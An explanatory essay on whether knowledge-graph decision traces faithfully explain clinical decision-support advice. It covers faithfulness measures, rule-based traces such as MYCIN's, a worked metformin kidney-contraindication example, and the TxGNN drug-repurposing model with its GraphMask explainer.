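# Can knowledge-graph decision traces explain clinical AI?

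## Knowledge graphs, decision traces and what makes an explanation faithful

A clinical decision support system is software that takes a patient's data and returns advice, such as a likely diagnosis, a test to order or a drug to prescribe. Some of these systems draw on a knowledge graph, a store of medical facts in which concepts such as diseases and drugs are nodes and the relations between them are labelled edges. Such a system can display a decision trace next to its advice. The trace, often a chain of facts from the graph, is offered as a record of how the system got from the patient's data to the recommendation. It looks like the reason for the recommendation, but the system may have reached its output some other way, and a clinician usually can't tell from the screen.

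Clinicians have practical grounds for wanting reasons at all. Seneviratne, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations*, note that healthcare providers may be less inclined to follow advice when they do not understand its source or whether it applies. A provider has to find the advice relevant to the patient, accept the research behind it as good enough to use under time pressure, and believe that the people in the studies resemble the person in the room. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, argue along similar lines about rare neuromuscular disease. Suppose a neurologist receives AI advice on whether a patient has myasthenia gravis or Lambert-Eaton syndrome, which look alike at first. Before acting, the neurologist needs to trace each claim to its source, confirm that the source supports it, and decide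 how much the system's confidence is worth for that disease. Mistaking myasthenia for Lambert-Eaton leads to the wrong immunotherapy. (This is an argument from the cost of error; they did not survey neurologists about it.)

### Triples, paths and hops

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) adopts an inclusive definition: a graph of data counts if its purpose is to collect and share knowledge about the world, with nodes for the things it covers and edges for the ways they are related. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes".

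Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, merged 20 sources into PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph with 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relations. Its edges between drugs and diseases include indications (the drug treats the disease), contraindications (patients with the disease should not take the drug) and off-label uses.

A path is a chain of triples. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) formally defines a path from entity e₁ to entity eₖ as an alternating sequence (e₁, r₁, e₂, r₂, …, eₖ) in which each entity, the relation after it and the next entity form a triple in the graph. Each relation is one hop, so the path's length is k − 1 hops. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) gives the example of a patient with fever,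 cough and sepsis, for whom two hops through a graph of 4.5 million concepts lead to "Pneumonia and influenza" as a possible diagnosis.

Not all medical knowledge can be stored as edges in a graph. Hogan and colleagues distinguish simple statements, which edges can represent, from general ones such as "all capitals are cities", which need rules or some other richer notation. When a fact is unknown, the usual practice is to leave the edge out, so a missing edge may mean that the relation does not exist, or only that nobody entered it.

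### A patient with an eGFR of 28

An invented patient has type 2 diabetes and an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 28 millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A decision support system reads the record, queries a graph of five triples and recommends metformin, a common diabetes drug. All five triples are based on one document, the US prescribing label in A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets* (2026).

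| Subject | Relation | Object | Part of the label that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | treats | type 2 diabetes | Indications and usage |
| metformin | lowers | liver glucose production | Mechanism of action |
| kidney | clears | metformin | Warning on lactic acidosis |
| metformin | contraindicated in | severe kidney impairment | Contraindications |
| severe kidney impairment | raises risk of | metformin-associated lactic acidosis | Warning on lactic acidosis |

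The last two rows make a two-hop path from metformin to lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The system displays something else:

patient → has → type 2 diabetes → treated by → metformin

This path also has two hops. The patient's record supplies the first, and the top row of the table supplies the second, read backwards.

The right-hand column of the table gives part of each fact's provenance, the record of where it came from, in which version and on what date. Seneviratne and colleagues built their provenance model around the questions a clinician would ask about a treatment suggestion: where it comes from, which publications support it and how recent it is. Recency can be ambiguous because a document and its sections can have different dates. The metformin label has an effective date of 4 February 2026 for the whole document, but 20 May 2025 for the sections behind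 the five triples.

Dates matter in a knowledge graph because the facts it records can change. Until 2016, metformin labels used blood creatinine levels to identify patients with poor kidney function who should avoid the drug. After reviewing newer studies, the FDA (2016), the US drug regulator, told manufacturers to use eGFR instead, to contraindicate the drug below an eGFR of 30, and to widen its use in patients with mild impairment and some with moderate impairment. A graph built from a 2015 label would therefore give the wrong answer for some patients today, and an undated edge would not show that the rule was old.

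### Four questions about one path

*Are its facts true?* In the example they are, since the patient has type 2 diabetes and metformin treats it. Provenance lets a reader check this, but a cited paper may not support the claim. When Ahmed and colleagues told the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to cite an entry in the PubMed literature database for every clinical claim, it produced 577 distinct identifiers. Only 15.3% led to papers on neuromuscular disease, while 78.9% led to real papers in unrelated fields, so a clinician who checked only that the papers existed would be wrongly reassured. Every identifier from their own graph-based system led to a paper in the right field. But when another language model audited 200 of that system's claims, it found that the cited abstract directly supported 53% and contradicted 1%. The rest were on the abstract's topic but not asserted in it. The paper's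 own abstract reports this result as 99% "claim-support agreement", which is generous.

The path is probably persuasive. It is short, it ends at a drug that some 14.4 million US outpatients received in 2014, and every doctor would recognise both steps.

Nobody can tell by reading the path whether it produced the recommendation. Suppose two systems display this same path. One looks up the patient's diagnoses, follows the "treats" edges and recommends the drug it finds. The other has learned from old prescriptions that people with similar records tend to get metformin. It makes its recommendation first, then searches the graph for any chain that connects the drug to the record. The two screens are identical, but the path produced the recommendation only in the first system.

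*Does it improve decisions?* For this patient it would do harm. The path leaves out the label's contraindication for metformin below an eGFR of 30, so a clinician who accepts the advice because of the path will prescribe a drug the patient should not have. Whether the path improves decisions more generally depends on what clinicians do with and without it over many cases, which can't be learned by inspecting the path.

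A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A system could apply an outdated kidney limit and show exactly what it did, and the trace would accurately record a mistake. The system that Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) describe in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* outputs "proofs", by which they mean inspectable records of premises, rules and conclusions, without independent verification that the logic is sound or the medical content is true.

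### Faithful and plausible explanations

The terms for the second and third questions come from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They trace this use of "faithful" back to 1985, but complain that many authors confuse the two properties and explain why that is dangerous. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge is confident in a mistaken idea of why the model reached its prediction.

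It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations will write ones that sound human, but nothing in that training ties the text to what the model computed.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Raters need the explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can only judge whether it sounds right. When a panel of physicians approves a graph path, they are confirming only that it makes medical sense. Comparing the explanation with one written by experts has the same problem, because the model scores well if it appears to reason as the experts think it should. An explanation method also has to explain the model's wrong outputs, for which no expert rationale exists.

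More surprisingly, they argue that better decisions don't show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed basis for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They admit the case is far-fetched, but the point also holds in milder cases. Users will benefit whenever explanations happen to look more convincing on correct outputs, whatever produced the explanations. For graph paths, this means that a successful trial with clinicians would answer the fourth question but not the third.

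Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and a critic who looks for an input where the two differ will find one. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

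One way to put faithfulness on a scale is to interfere with the path and watch the output. Write f for the system, x for a case, G for the whole graph and P for the part of the displayed path that lies in the graph. In the metformin example P is the single edge "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes"; the diagnosis belongs to x and stays put. Run the system three times on each case: with the whole graph, with the graph minus P, and with P as the only thing in the graph. Then, over a set of cases,

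necessity = (number of cases where f(x, G without P) ≠ f(x, G)) ÷ (number of cases)

sufficiency = (number of cases where f(x, P alone) = f(x, G)) ÷ (number of cases)

These follow the measures in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022), which took the idea from causal inference theory. The five invented patients below all have type 2 diabetes and are all shown the same path. Patient A is the one with the eGFR of 28.

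| Patient | Whole graph | Without the path | Path alone | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | metformin | metformin | metformin | no | yes |
| B | metformin | no drug | metformin | yes | yes |
| C | metformin | insulin | no drug | yes | no |
| D | metformin | metformin | metformin | no | yes |
| E | metformin | metformin | no drug | no | no |

Removing the path changes the output for patients B and C, so necessity is 2/5, or 40%. The path alone reproduces the output for A, B and D, so sufficiency is 3/5, or 60%. Tan and colleagues combine the two scores as 2 × necessity × sufficiency ÷ (necessity + sufficiency), which gives 0.48 here. This combined score doesn't show that the path is both necessary and sufficient for only one of the five patients, B.

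In row A, the system recommends metformin however the graph is changed, as it would if it ignored the graph altogether, yet sufficiency still counts the row as a success. Running the system again with an empty graph would help check this. If it still recommends metformin, the path should get no credit for the recommendation. Low necessity is also ambiguous. The system may not have used the path, or it may have switched to a second route to the same drug, such as one through liver glucose production, when the first was deleted. Deleting both routes together would help distinguish these cases.

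Sufficiency and necessity can each be satisfied by an unhelpful explanation. Tan and colleagues point out that the whole graph is always sufficient, because it reproduces its own output, but it explains nothing. Necessity favours fragments, because removing one small piece can be enough to change the output. Their test on a model that predicts which molecules cause genetic mutations showed both tendencies. With one explanation method, the selected part of the molecule reproduced the prediction by itself in 97% of cases, and removing it changed the prediction in 72%. A rival method scored 96% on removal but only 7% on reproduction, so it would have looked excellent on the removal score alone.

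Reporting a single score is still common. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) describes necessary and sufficient explanations as the two usual types for predictions about missing facts in a knowledge graph. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) says that existing methods aimed for necessity or sufficiency, or a rough compromise between them. It proposes using the probability that an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. Because this probability is hard to obtain directly, the paper's method uses a lower bound.

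### How a trace comes about

The likely results of these tests depend on where the trace came from. In some systems, the trace is the calculation itself. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), which Das and colleagues built on, describes a reasoner that displays the same quantities it uses to score each disease. In other systems, a trained model makes the prediction, and a separate method called an explainer selects the edges that seem to have influenced it. The model may be a graph neural network, which turns each node into a list of numbers by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Sometimes the trace is text that a language model reads or writes. For example, Gao's system ranks paths from a medical graph and places the best ones in the model's prompt.

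Jacovi and Goldberg would test a decision trace even when the trace is itself the calculation, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be tested like any other. They cite attention, the weights by which a language model draws on different words of its input. Researchers had taken those weights for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

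## Rule-based systems whose trace is the calculation

Some clinical systems give advice by applying written rules, or a fixed scoring formula, to facts in a graph. Such a system can record each step as it runs, so anyone with the record can rerun the steps and check whether they produce the same advice. If they do, a reader can learn much of whether and how the advice depends on those steps by reading the rules, whereas most displayed paths have to be tested by experiment.

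### A kidney rule for metformin

Take the invented patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 28, for whom the earlier system recommended metformin. A second system has the same five triples and three rules:

- R1: an eGFR below 30 means severe kidney impairment.
- R2: if the patient has a condition in which a drug is contraindicated, block the drug.
- R3: if a drug treats the patient's disease and R2 has not blocked it, recommend it.

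| Inputs | Rule | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR 28 | R1 fired | severe kidney impairment | Metformin label, contraindications |
| severe kidney impairment; "metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney impairment" | R2 fired | metformin blocked | Metformin label, contraindications |
| type 2 diabetes; "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes"; metformin blocked | R3 did not fire | no recommendation of metformin | Metformin label, indications |

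A reader can now test the effect of changes. If the eGFR is 60, R1 does not fire and R3 recommends metformin. If the eGFR is 28 but someone deletes the contraindication edge, the system also recommends metformin, so that edge is necessary in the sense of the earlier tests.

The rules also fail when nobody has measured the patient's eGFR. A missing value is not below 30, so R1 doesn't fire, and the system recommends metformin without a check of kidney function. To fix this, the system needs a fourth rule that requires an eGFR before R3 can run, and it needs to store "measured and normal" differently from "not measured".

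### Scoring one finding

Findings are rarely as clear-cut as a contraindication, so many systems add up scores. Surajit Das's *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* describes a reasoner for dengue, malaria and influenza. Each disease has its own list of findings, and each finding has four numbers that Das set by hand, drawing mainly on guidance from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

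| Number | What it expresses | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Role | how characteristic the finding is of the disease | 1 (settles the diagnosis) down to 0.15 (nonspecific), or −0.5 (excludes the disease) |
| Importance | how much the finding matters in practice | 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 |
| Support | how much a match counts for the disease | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 or 0 |
| Contradiction | how much a mismatch counts against it | 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 or 0 |

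Support and contradiction are separate because they can differ widely in strength. The presence of a rare but highly characteristic sign is strong evidence for a diagnosis, but its absence is only weak evidence against it.

The first step is to match the patient's value to the textbook picture of the disease. Suppose the textbook picture includes low platelets (the cells that help blood clot), the normal range starts at 150, and the patient's count is 90. For a value that should be low, the formula is

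match = 1 − exp(−5 × (150 − 90) ÷ 150) = 0.86

Some findings have several components. Fever, for example, has an onset, a duration and a temperature. The reasoner combines the component matches into one number from 0 to 1, the Information Gate or IG, using two quantities: how closely the pattern of matches follows the textbook pattern, and how large the matches are overall. With a single component the first quantity is 1 whenever there is any match at all, so

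IG = √((1² + 0.86²) ÷ 2) = 0.93

An S-shaped curve, f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × exp(−10 × (x − 0.85))), then shrinks weak matches. The finding's contributions are

for = f(IG) × role × importance × support

against = f(1 − IG) × contradiction

The table below uses illustrative values from Das's scales, with role at 0.7, importance at 0.75, support at 0.8 and contradiction at 0.4.

| Platelet count | IG | For | Against | Net |
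|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.93 | 0.411 | 0.003 | +0.408 |
| 149 | 0.71 | 0.348 | 0.028 | +0.320 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.396 | −0.394 |
| not measured | none | none | none | left out |

The last two rows show how the reasoner distinguishes a finding that is absent from one that nobody looked for. It treats a normal count as evidence against the disease. It leaves a missing count out of both the patient's total and the textbook total used as the divisor, so the missing count is evidence neither for nor against the disease. A separate coverage figure records how much of the useful evidence was available, because two patients can get similar scores from very different amounts of data.

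The row for 149 looks wrong. A count one unit below normal gets more than three quarters of the credit of a count of 90, because a one-component finding with any match can't have an IG below 0.71. Whether or not Das intended this, anyone can find it with the formula and a calculator, which is an advantage over a model whose reasoning is spread across thousands of learned numbers.

### From the scores to a diagnosis

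In the study by Das and colleagues, patient 152's dengue score can be recomputed from the trace. The trace gives an evidence score of 0.1179 and two measures of how well the patient's most characteristic findings fit the textbook profile, 0.7062 and 0.6737. The sum of all three, divided by the 3 that a perfect textbook case would get, is 0.4993, which matches the disease score in the trace. Hard rules can override this calculation. A close match on a finding that settles the diagnosis sets the score to 1, and one on a finding that excludes the disease sets it to 0, although the six evaluations included no excluding findings.

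The diagnosis is harder to replay. The reasoner takes four numbers for each patient (the three above and the coverage figure) and uses a clustering algorithm to divide the whole cohort into two groups. It labels the group with the higher average scores as having the disease. Each patient's label therefore depends partly on who else was in the dataset, so a clinician with one patient's trace can check the score but not the label.

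Some quantities in the trace also make no difference to the label. When Das set every importance number to 1, no label changed in the malaria or influenza cohorts. Removing the PCR result, a laboratory test that the trace lists as decisive evidence of influenza, changed no influenza labels either, but removing both the PCR result and the rapid antigen test cut accuracy from 91% to 54%. An item can be part of the calculation without being necessary for the label, which is a reason to run deletion tests even on systems like this one.

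An open calculation can still produce a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy across the six cohorts ranged from 55.8% to 99.6%. The lowest figure came from a dengue cohort with mostly routine blood counts. Because 68% of those patients had dengue, diagnosing dengue in every patient would have been more accurate.

### What the explanation engine stores

The explanation engine of Das and colleagues turns the reasoner's output into recommendations with traces. For each finding, it separately tracks whether anyone measured it, how completely the record represents it, and how well it matches the disease. Patient 152 had a white cell measurement that didn't match dengue at all (an IG of 0) and no result for NS1, a dengue antigen test. Storing both as zeros would hide this difference. Of the two, only the missing NS1 result can lead the engine to recommend a test, and only if a written policy lists that test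 for dengue.

Each step of the trace stores its premises, the rule's identifier, the conclusion and a reason or source. The engine recommends tests, supportive care such as rest and fluids, and review by a clinician, but it doesn't prescribe drugs.

Das and colleagues tested whether these distinctions matter by running 30 patients against the three diseases with a cruder version that treated incomplete or non-matching findings as missing. The diagnostic scores didn't change, but the recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 traces. The cruder version added 30 recommendations, including ten for tests that looked unnecessary, and removed ten for urgent review. In those ten cases, it treated a partly recorded warning sign of severe dengue as unobserved, so the urgent-review rule didn't fire and the patient was advised to rest and drink fluids instead. The experiment shows that the way a system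 handles missing data can change the advice a patient gets, though it doesn't show which advice was medically right.

Das and colleagues describe the traces as partial execution records because several kinds of step keep at most eight findings, and the step that reports supporting evidence leaves out the numerical condition it tested.

### What the validation tested

The main audit covered 11,289 patients from public datasets, each assessed for all three diseases, for a total of 33,867 patient-disease traces. Das and colleagues compared 203,202 numbers in the traces with the reasoner's results, and all matched. Every finding pointed to a source file that existed. In 0.71% of the 1.7 million rows of evidence, one part of the output listed a finding as observed while another listed it as missing. All of these conflicts came from five repeated patterns in how the datasets were encoded. An error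 in the other direction would be more worrying, because if the data wrongly marked a test as done, the engine would not recommend it and this audit could not detect the mistake.

They then planted faults in the 90 traces from the 30 patients. Each trace got five faults, one at a time: empty premises, a false statement about the patient, an unknown rule, a source file that didn't exist, and a test that wasn't in the policy. The checking program caught all 450 and accepted all 90 unaltered traces. The result is good, but the test was narrow because each fault conflicts with something the program can look up. If someone had typed 20 instead of 30 into the metformin rule R1, the premises, rule identifier and source file would all still pass.

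These checks test internal consistency. They don't establish that the medical knowledge is correct or that clinicians decide better with the traces, and Das and colleagues claim neither. Two clinicians among the co-authors reviewed the recommendation policy, and there was no other clinical review. The reports come from fixed templates. Using a language model to write them is future work, so the results don't show whether its summaries would be faithful to the trace.

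### What a record needs for replay

A trace that makes sense today may be impossible to replay in two years, after the graph and the software have changed, so the record has to include everything that could alter the result.

| What to keep | In the metformin case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Patient inputs | eGFR 28 with its unit and date, and which fields were blank | a blank and a normal value call for different rules |
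| Graph version | the five triples as they stood that day | a graph from 2015 would hold the old creatinine limits |
| Rule version | the exact text of R1 to R3 | someone may since have added the missing-eGFR rule |
| Thresholds | 30 | a hospital may be able to change them without touching the rules |
| Scores | none here; every intermediate score in Das's reasoner | they show where a rerun first departs from the original |
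| Sources | label section and effective date | a reader can check the rule as well as run it |
| Software version | the release that ran the rules | a bug fix can change the output of an unchanged rule |

For a system like Das's, the list would also need the cohort that fixed the two groups.

Published designs don't always include all of this. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes an audit log that an investigator could replay. The log would record the time, the user, the question, the patient data used, the documents retrieved, the chain of inference and the final output. The paper's best idea is to log every update to the knowledge base too, so that an auditor can recover what it contained on the day of the advice. But the listed fields don't include the software version. The log would also store patient data only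 as hashes, which can show whether a value has changed but can't be used to recover it, so the hospital would have to keep the original data as well. Alu and Oluwadare have not built the proposed system.

### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Researchers built a working version of this kind of trace in the 1970s. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which organisms might be responsible and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules from medical experts, each with a number showing how certain its conclusion was.

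*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question MYCIN. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established three facts about the organism, from its staining, shape and use of oxygen. If the infection came from outside the hospital, MYCIN would use the rule to conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the larger goal behind this conclusion. The doctor could type HOW to see the basis for a fact. MYCIN displayed the rules it had used if it had inferred the fact, or printed "You said so" and the number of the question if the doctor had supplied it.

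MYCIN based these answers on a record of every goal, every rule it tried, and why each failed rule had failed. It could therefore also explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion, which is impossible with only a single path from patient to drug.

William Clancey then tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that accurate answers to WHY and HOW weren't enough. In a famous example, a rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under 8. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a reprint of Clancey's 1983 paper, explains that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule includes none of this. MYCIN could faithfully report that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was 6, but it couldn't explain why age mattered. Wallis and Shortliffe make the same complaint about a rule that pairs the antibiotic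 carbenicillin with a second drug without mentioning that the two work better together.

The omission matters most when a doctor should break the rule. A doctor deciding whether to give tetracycline to a child with a life-threatening infection, despite the age limit, can't weigh the two risks without knowing that the limit exists because the drug stains children's teeth.

Clancey found other gaps. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, but nothing recorded that the condition was there to avoid a pointless question. MYCIN often asked one question before another only because someone had entered the rules in that order. A student who took the trace as a model of medical reasoning would also learn some patterns that came from how the program was written and had no medical basis.

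Even carefully written rules can lack justifications. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, very often they couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Experts skip the intermediate steps because those steps seldom change from one patient to the next. There is also no natural place to stop adding steps; the tetracycline explanation, for example, soon involves chemical bonding. A satisfying justification can also be false. To remember that low glucose in spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose. The rule still works, although biologists have discredited that explanation.

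The metformin trace has the same gap as the tetracycline rule. R1 and R2 block the drug without using the triples about the kidney clearing metformin or about lactic acidosis. A designer could display those two facts next to the recommendation, which would help a doctor judge an unusual case. But deleting them from the graph would not change the recommendation, because they justify the rules and no rule uses them. An honest display would show both the trace and these facts, labeled separately as "what the system did" and "why the rule exists".

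Seneviratne and colleagues built a provenance model that links each formal rule to the guideline recommendation behind it, the sentences of evidence for that recommendation, the studies those sentences cite and, where the guideline gives one, a grade for the quality of the evidence. That would let a doctor see who made the rule and on what grounds, but it wouldn't settle whether the rule is right. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gave up the earlier view that a justification objectively documents a rule's correctness. A justification is better understood as a design rationale, which records what was wrong with the previous version and which people can dispute as circumstances change.

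### What explicit rules cost

Someone has to write the rules and keep them current. Seneviratne and colleagues extracted 19 criteria from the seventh edition of the US staging manual for breast cancer and 407 from the eighth, which had added biological markers to the size and spread of the tumour. They used scripts to turn the criteria into formal rules, but somebody still has to check the result. Old rules are hard to revise if nobody recorded their purpose. Clancey spent many hours consulting the people who had written MYCIN's rules in order to reorganise them.

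Explicit rules also need exact numbers, which medical guidelines often don't give. *A Transparent Rule-Based Decision-Support Prototype for Diabetic Menu Planning* (Marić, Antoska Knights and colleagues, 2026) describes a meal planner that prints the conditions it triggered and the warnings it raised. The Croatian guidelines behind it recommend limiting saturated fat but give no single figure in grams, so the team chose 14 grams a day. They also had to choose how far a day's menu could deviate from its energy target. Of 117,649 possible menus, 2.7% were acceptable with a tolerance of 5%, and 9.5% with a tolerance of 10%. The paper states which limits the team chose, but unless a trace also labels them, users could mistake them for guideline recommendations.

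Das's weights raise the same concern, though perhaps less than expected. Nearly all the labels stayed the same in the four cohorts where Das varied the settings of the S-shaped curve. This is reassuring about those settings, but it doesn't validate the hundreds of judgements about which findings are "major" and which are "supportive".

Das's reasoner also covers only dengue, malaria and influenza. A patient with typhoid still gets a ranking of those three, because a disease absent from the graph can't appear in the trace. The reasoner adds up findings one by one, whereas a doctor may read an unusual combination of platelet and white cell counts as a single clue.

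A full trace is too long to read during a consultation. The audit by Das and colleagues averages about 51 rows of evidence for each patient and disease, or about 150 for each patient. The 30 cases they ran from start to finish had three to seven steps each, but a limit of eight findings in some steps helped keep them short. Alu and Oluwadare suggest showing a brief version first and letting the clinician open the full record when needed. That seems sensible, provided the full record exists and the brief version doesn't hide a finding that should have changed the decision.

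## Paths selected to explain a graph neural network

A graph neural network has no written rules to rerun, and the paths displayed with its predictions usually come from a separate explainer.

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a model for finding new uses for existing drugs. It is a useful example because later models reuse its data and are compared with it. Given a disease, TxGNN ranks 7,957 drugs by how likely each is to treat the disease, and separately by how likely each is to be contraindicated. It covers 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. Its input is a disease, not a patient, so for the patient with an eGFR of 28 it would receive only "type 2 diabetes". Huang and colleagues leave patient data to future work.

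### How TxGNN scores a drug

TxGNN's medical graph has 123,527 nodes. Each node starts as a list of random numbers, which the network then updates in rounds, called layers, by message passing. In each layer, the network does three things for every node:

1. It multiplies each neighbour's list by a table of learned weights, with a different table for each type of relation. The result is that neighbour's message.
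2. It averages the messages that arrive through the same type of relation.
3. It adds those averages to the node's own list.

After one layer, a disease's list reflects its genes and symptoms. After two, it also reflects whatever those genes and symptoms connect to. Training adjusts the weights until known drug-disease pairs score high and made-up pairs score low.

To score a pair, TxGNN multiplies the disease's list, the drug's list and a list of learned weights for the relation, position by position, and adds up the products:

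score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−sum of (disease × relation × drug)))

Suppose each list has only two numbers. The disease is (2, 1), the drug is (1, −1) and the weights for "treats" are (1, 0.5). The products are 2 and −0.5, the sum is 1.5, and the score is 0.82. With weights of (−1, 1) for "contraindicated in", the sum is −3 and the score is 0.05.

TxGNN builds the two lists separately and multiplies them at the end, so no step in this calculation follows a path from the disease to the drug. Facts along a connecting path may well have shaped both lists, but all the other facts near either node shaped them too.

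### Borrowing from similar diseases

Rare diseases have few edges, so message passing gives them poor lists. TxGNN compensates by borrowing from similar diseases. It measures similarity by counting the neighbours that two diseases share among genes and proteins, symptoms, environmental exposures and other diseases. It takes the most similar diseases, averages their lists with more weight on the closer matches, and mixes the result into the disease's own list:

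final list = c × (average of similar diseases) + (1 − c) × (own list)

c = 0.7 × exp(−0.7 × n) + 0.2

Here n is the disease's number of connections.

| Connections (n) | Weight on similar diseases (c) | Weight on the disease's own list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The 0.2 at the end of the formula means that similar diseases always supply at least a fifth of the mix, even for a thoroughly studied disease. They may supply far more for some diseases, depending on what n counts. In the paper's notation, n is the number of neighbours under a single type of relation, but the surrounding text describes it more loosely as how well the graph covers the disease. If the relation is "treated by", every disease without a known drug falls in the top row, and nine tenths of its list comes from similar diseases.

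A clinician would want to know about this, because arguing that a drug suits similar diseases is different from arguing that it acts on a gene involved in the patient's disease. The TxGNN screen has a control panel, a threshold for hiding weaker edges, a map of the drugs and a panel of paths. None of these lists the diseases that TxGNN borrowed from, or their weights. The explainer isn't designed to find them either, because it scores messages that travel along edges, and the borrowing happens after message passing has finished.

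Another disease can still turn up in a path. For a rare disorder of water balance called NSIAD, TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite fifth and displayed this route:

NSIAD → gene AVPR2 → congestive heart failure → gene NPR1 → amyl nitrite

TxGNN may have borrowed from heart failure, but the path doesn't show whether it did. A short list of the diseases it borrowed from, with their weights and the value of c, would show this, and TxGNN already computes all of it.

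### How GraphMask chooses edges

TxGNN's explainer adapts GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) introduced in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* to explain language-processing models. Huang and colleagues call the method "self-explanatory", but GraphMask's designers describe it as post-hoc. It requires a trained predictor and does not change its weights.

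For every edge in every layer, a small classifier takes the messages of the two nodes the edge joins and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.5, the message passes. Otherwise GraphMask replaces it with a learned list of numbers that all edges of that type share within the layer. Deleting the message instead is risky, because a network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them are removed. The classifier learns to block as many messages as it can while keeping the network's predictions within a set margin of the originals.

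The number between 0 and 1 becomes the edge's importance. An importance of 0.9 means that the classifier strongly favours keeping the message. It doesn't mean that the edge supplied 90% of the score, or that the score would fall much without it.

GraphMask trains one classifier on many examples, and the classifier never sees the final prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this design to avoid what they call hindsight bias, which they demonstrated on a task with a known answer. Each graph in the task has 6 to 12 coloured edges, and the network must decide, for example, whether more are black than blue. A network that gets every case right has to count both colours, so a faithful explanation should keep all the black and blue edges and drop the rest.

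| Method | Selected edges that the network needs | Needed edges that the method selects |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest set that gives the same answer | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer, which fits a mask to each prediction | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, refitted to each prediction | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's response as an input fades in | 88.3% | 93.5% |
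| GraphMask, trained across examples | 98.8% | 100% |

The smallest-set search found explanations that are very short and perfectly sufficient in the sense defined earlier, but don't show that the network counts edges. If a graph has four black edges and two blue ones, a single black edge gives the same answer, because it still outnumbers zero blue edges. When black edges don't outnumber blue ones, an empty graph gives the right answer. A short medical path that reproduces a recommendation by itself could be misleading in the same way.

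GraphMask did very well on this task, which is a point in TxGNN's favour. But the task had a known answer and involved at most a dozen edges. In a medical graph, nobody knows which edges the network needs, so Huang and colleagues had to test their explainer indirectly.

### What the fidelity test measured

They removed parts of the graph and measured the effect on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. For a given cut-off in TxGNN's ranking of drug-disease pairs, precision is the share of pairs above the cut-off that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct pairs that lie above it. Moving the cut-off down the ranking traces a curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1.

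| Edges in use | Share of the graph | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Importance below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

This is good evidence that the selected edges matter as a group. The loss of 0.004 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. Removing 85% of the graph also reduced performance much less than removing the other 15%, so the number of missing edges alone can't explain the fall to 0.628.

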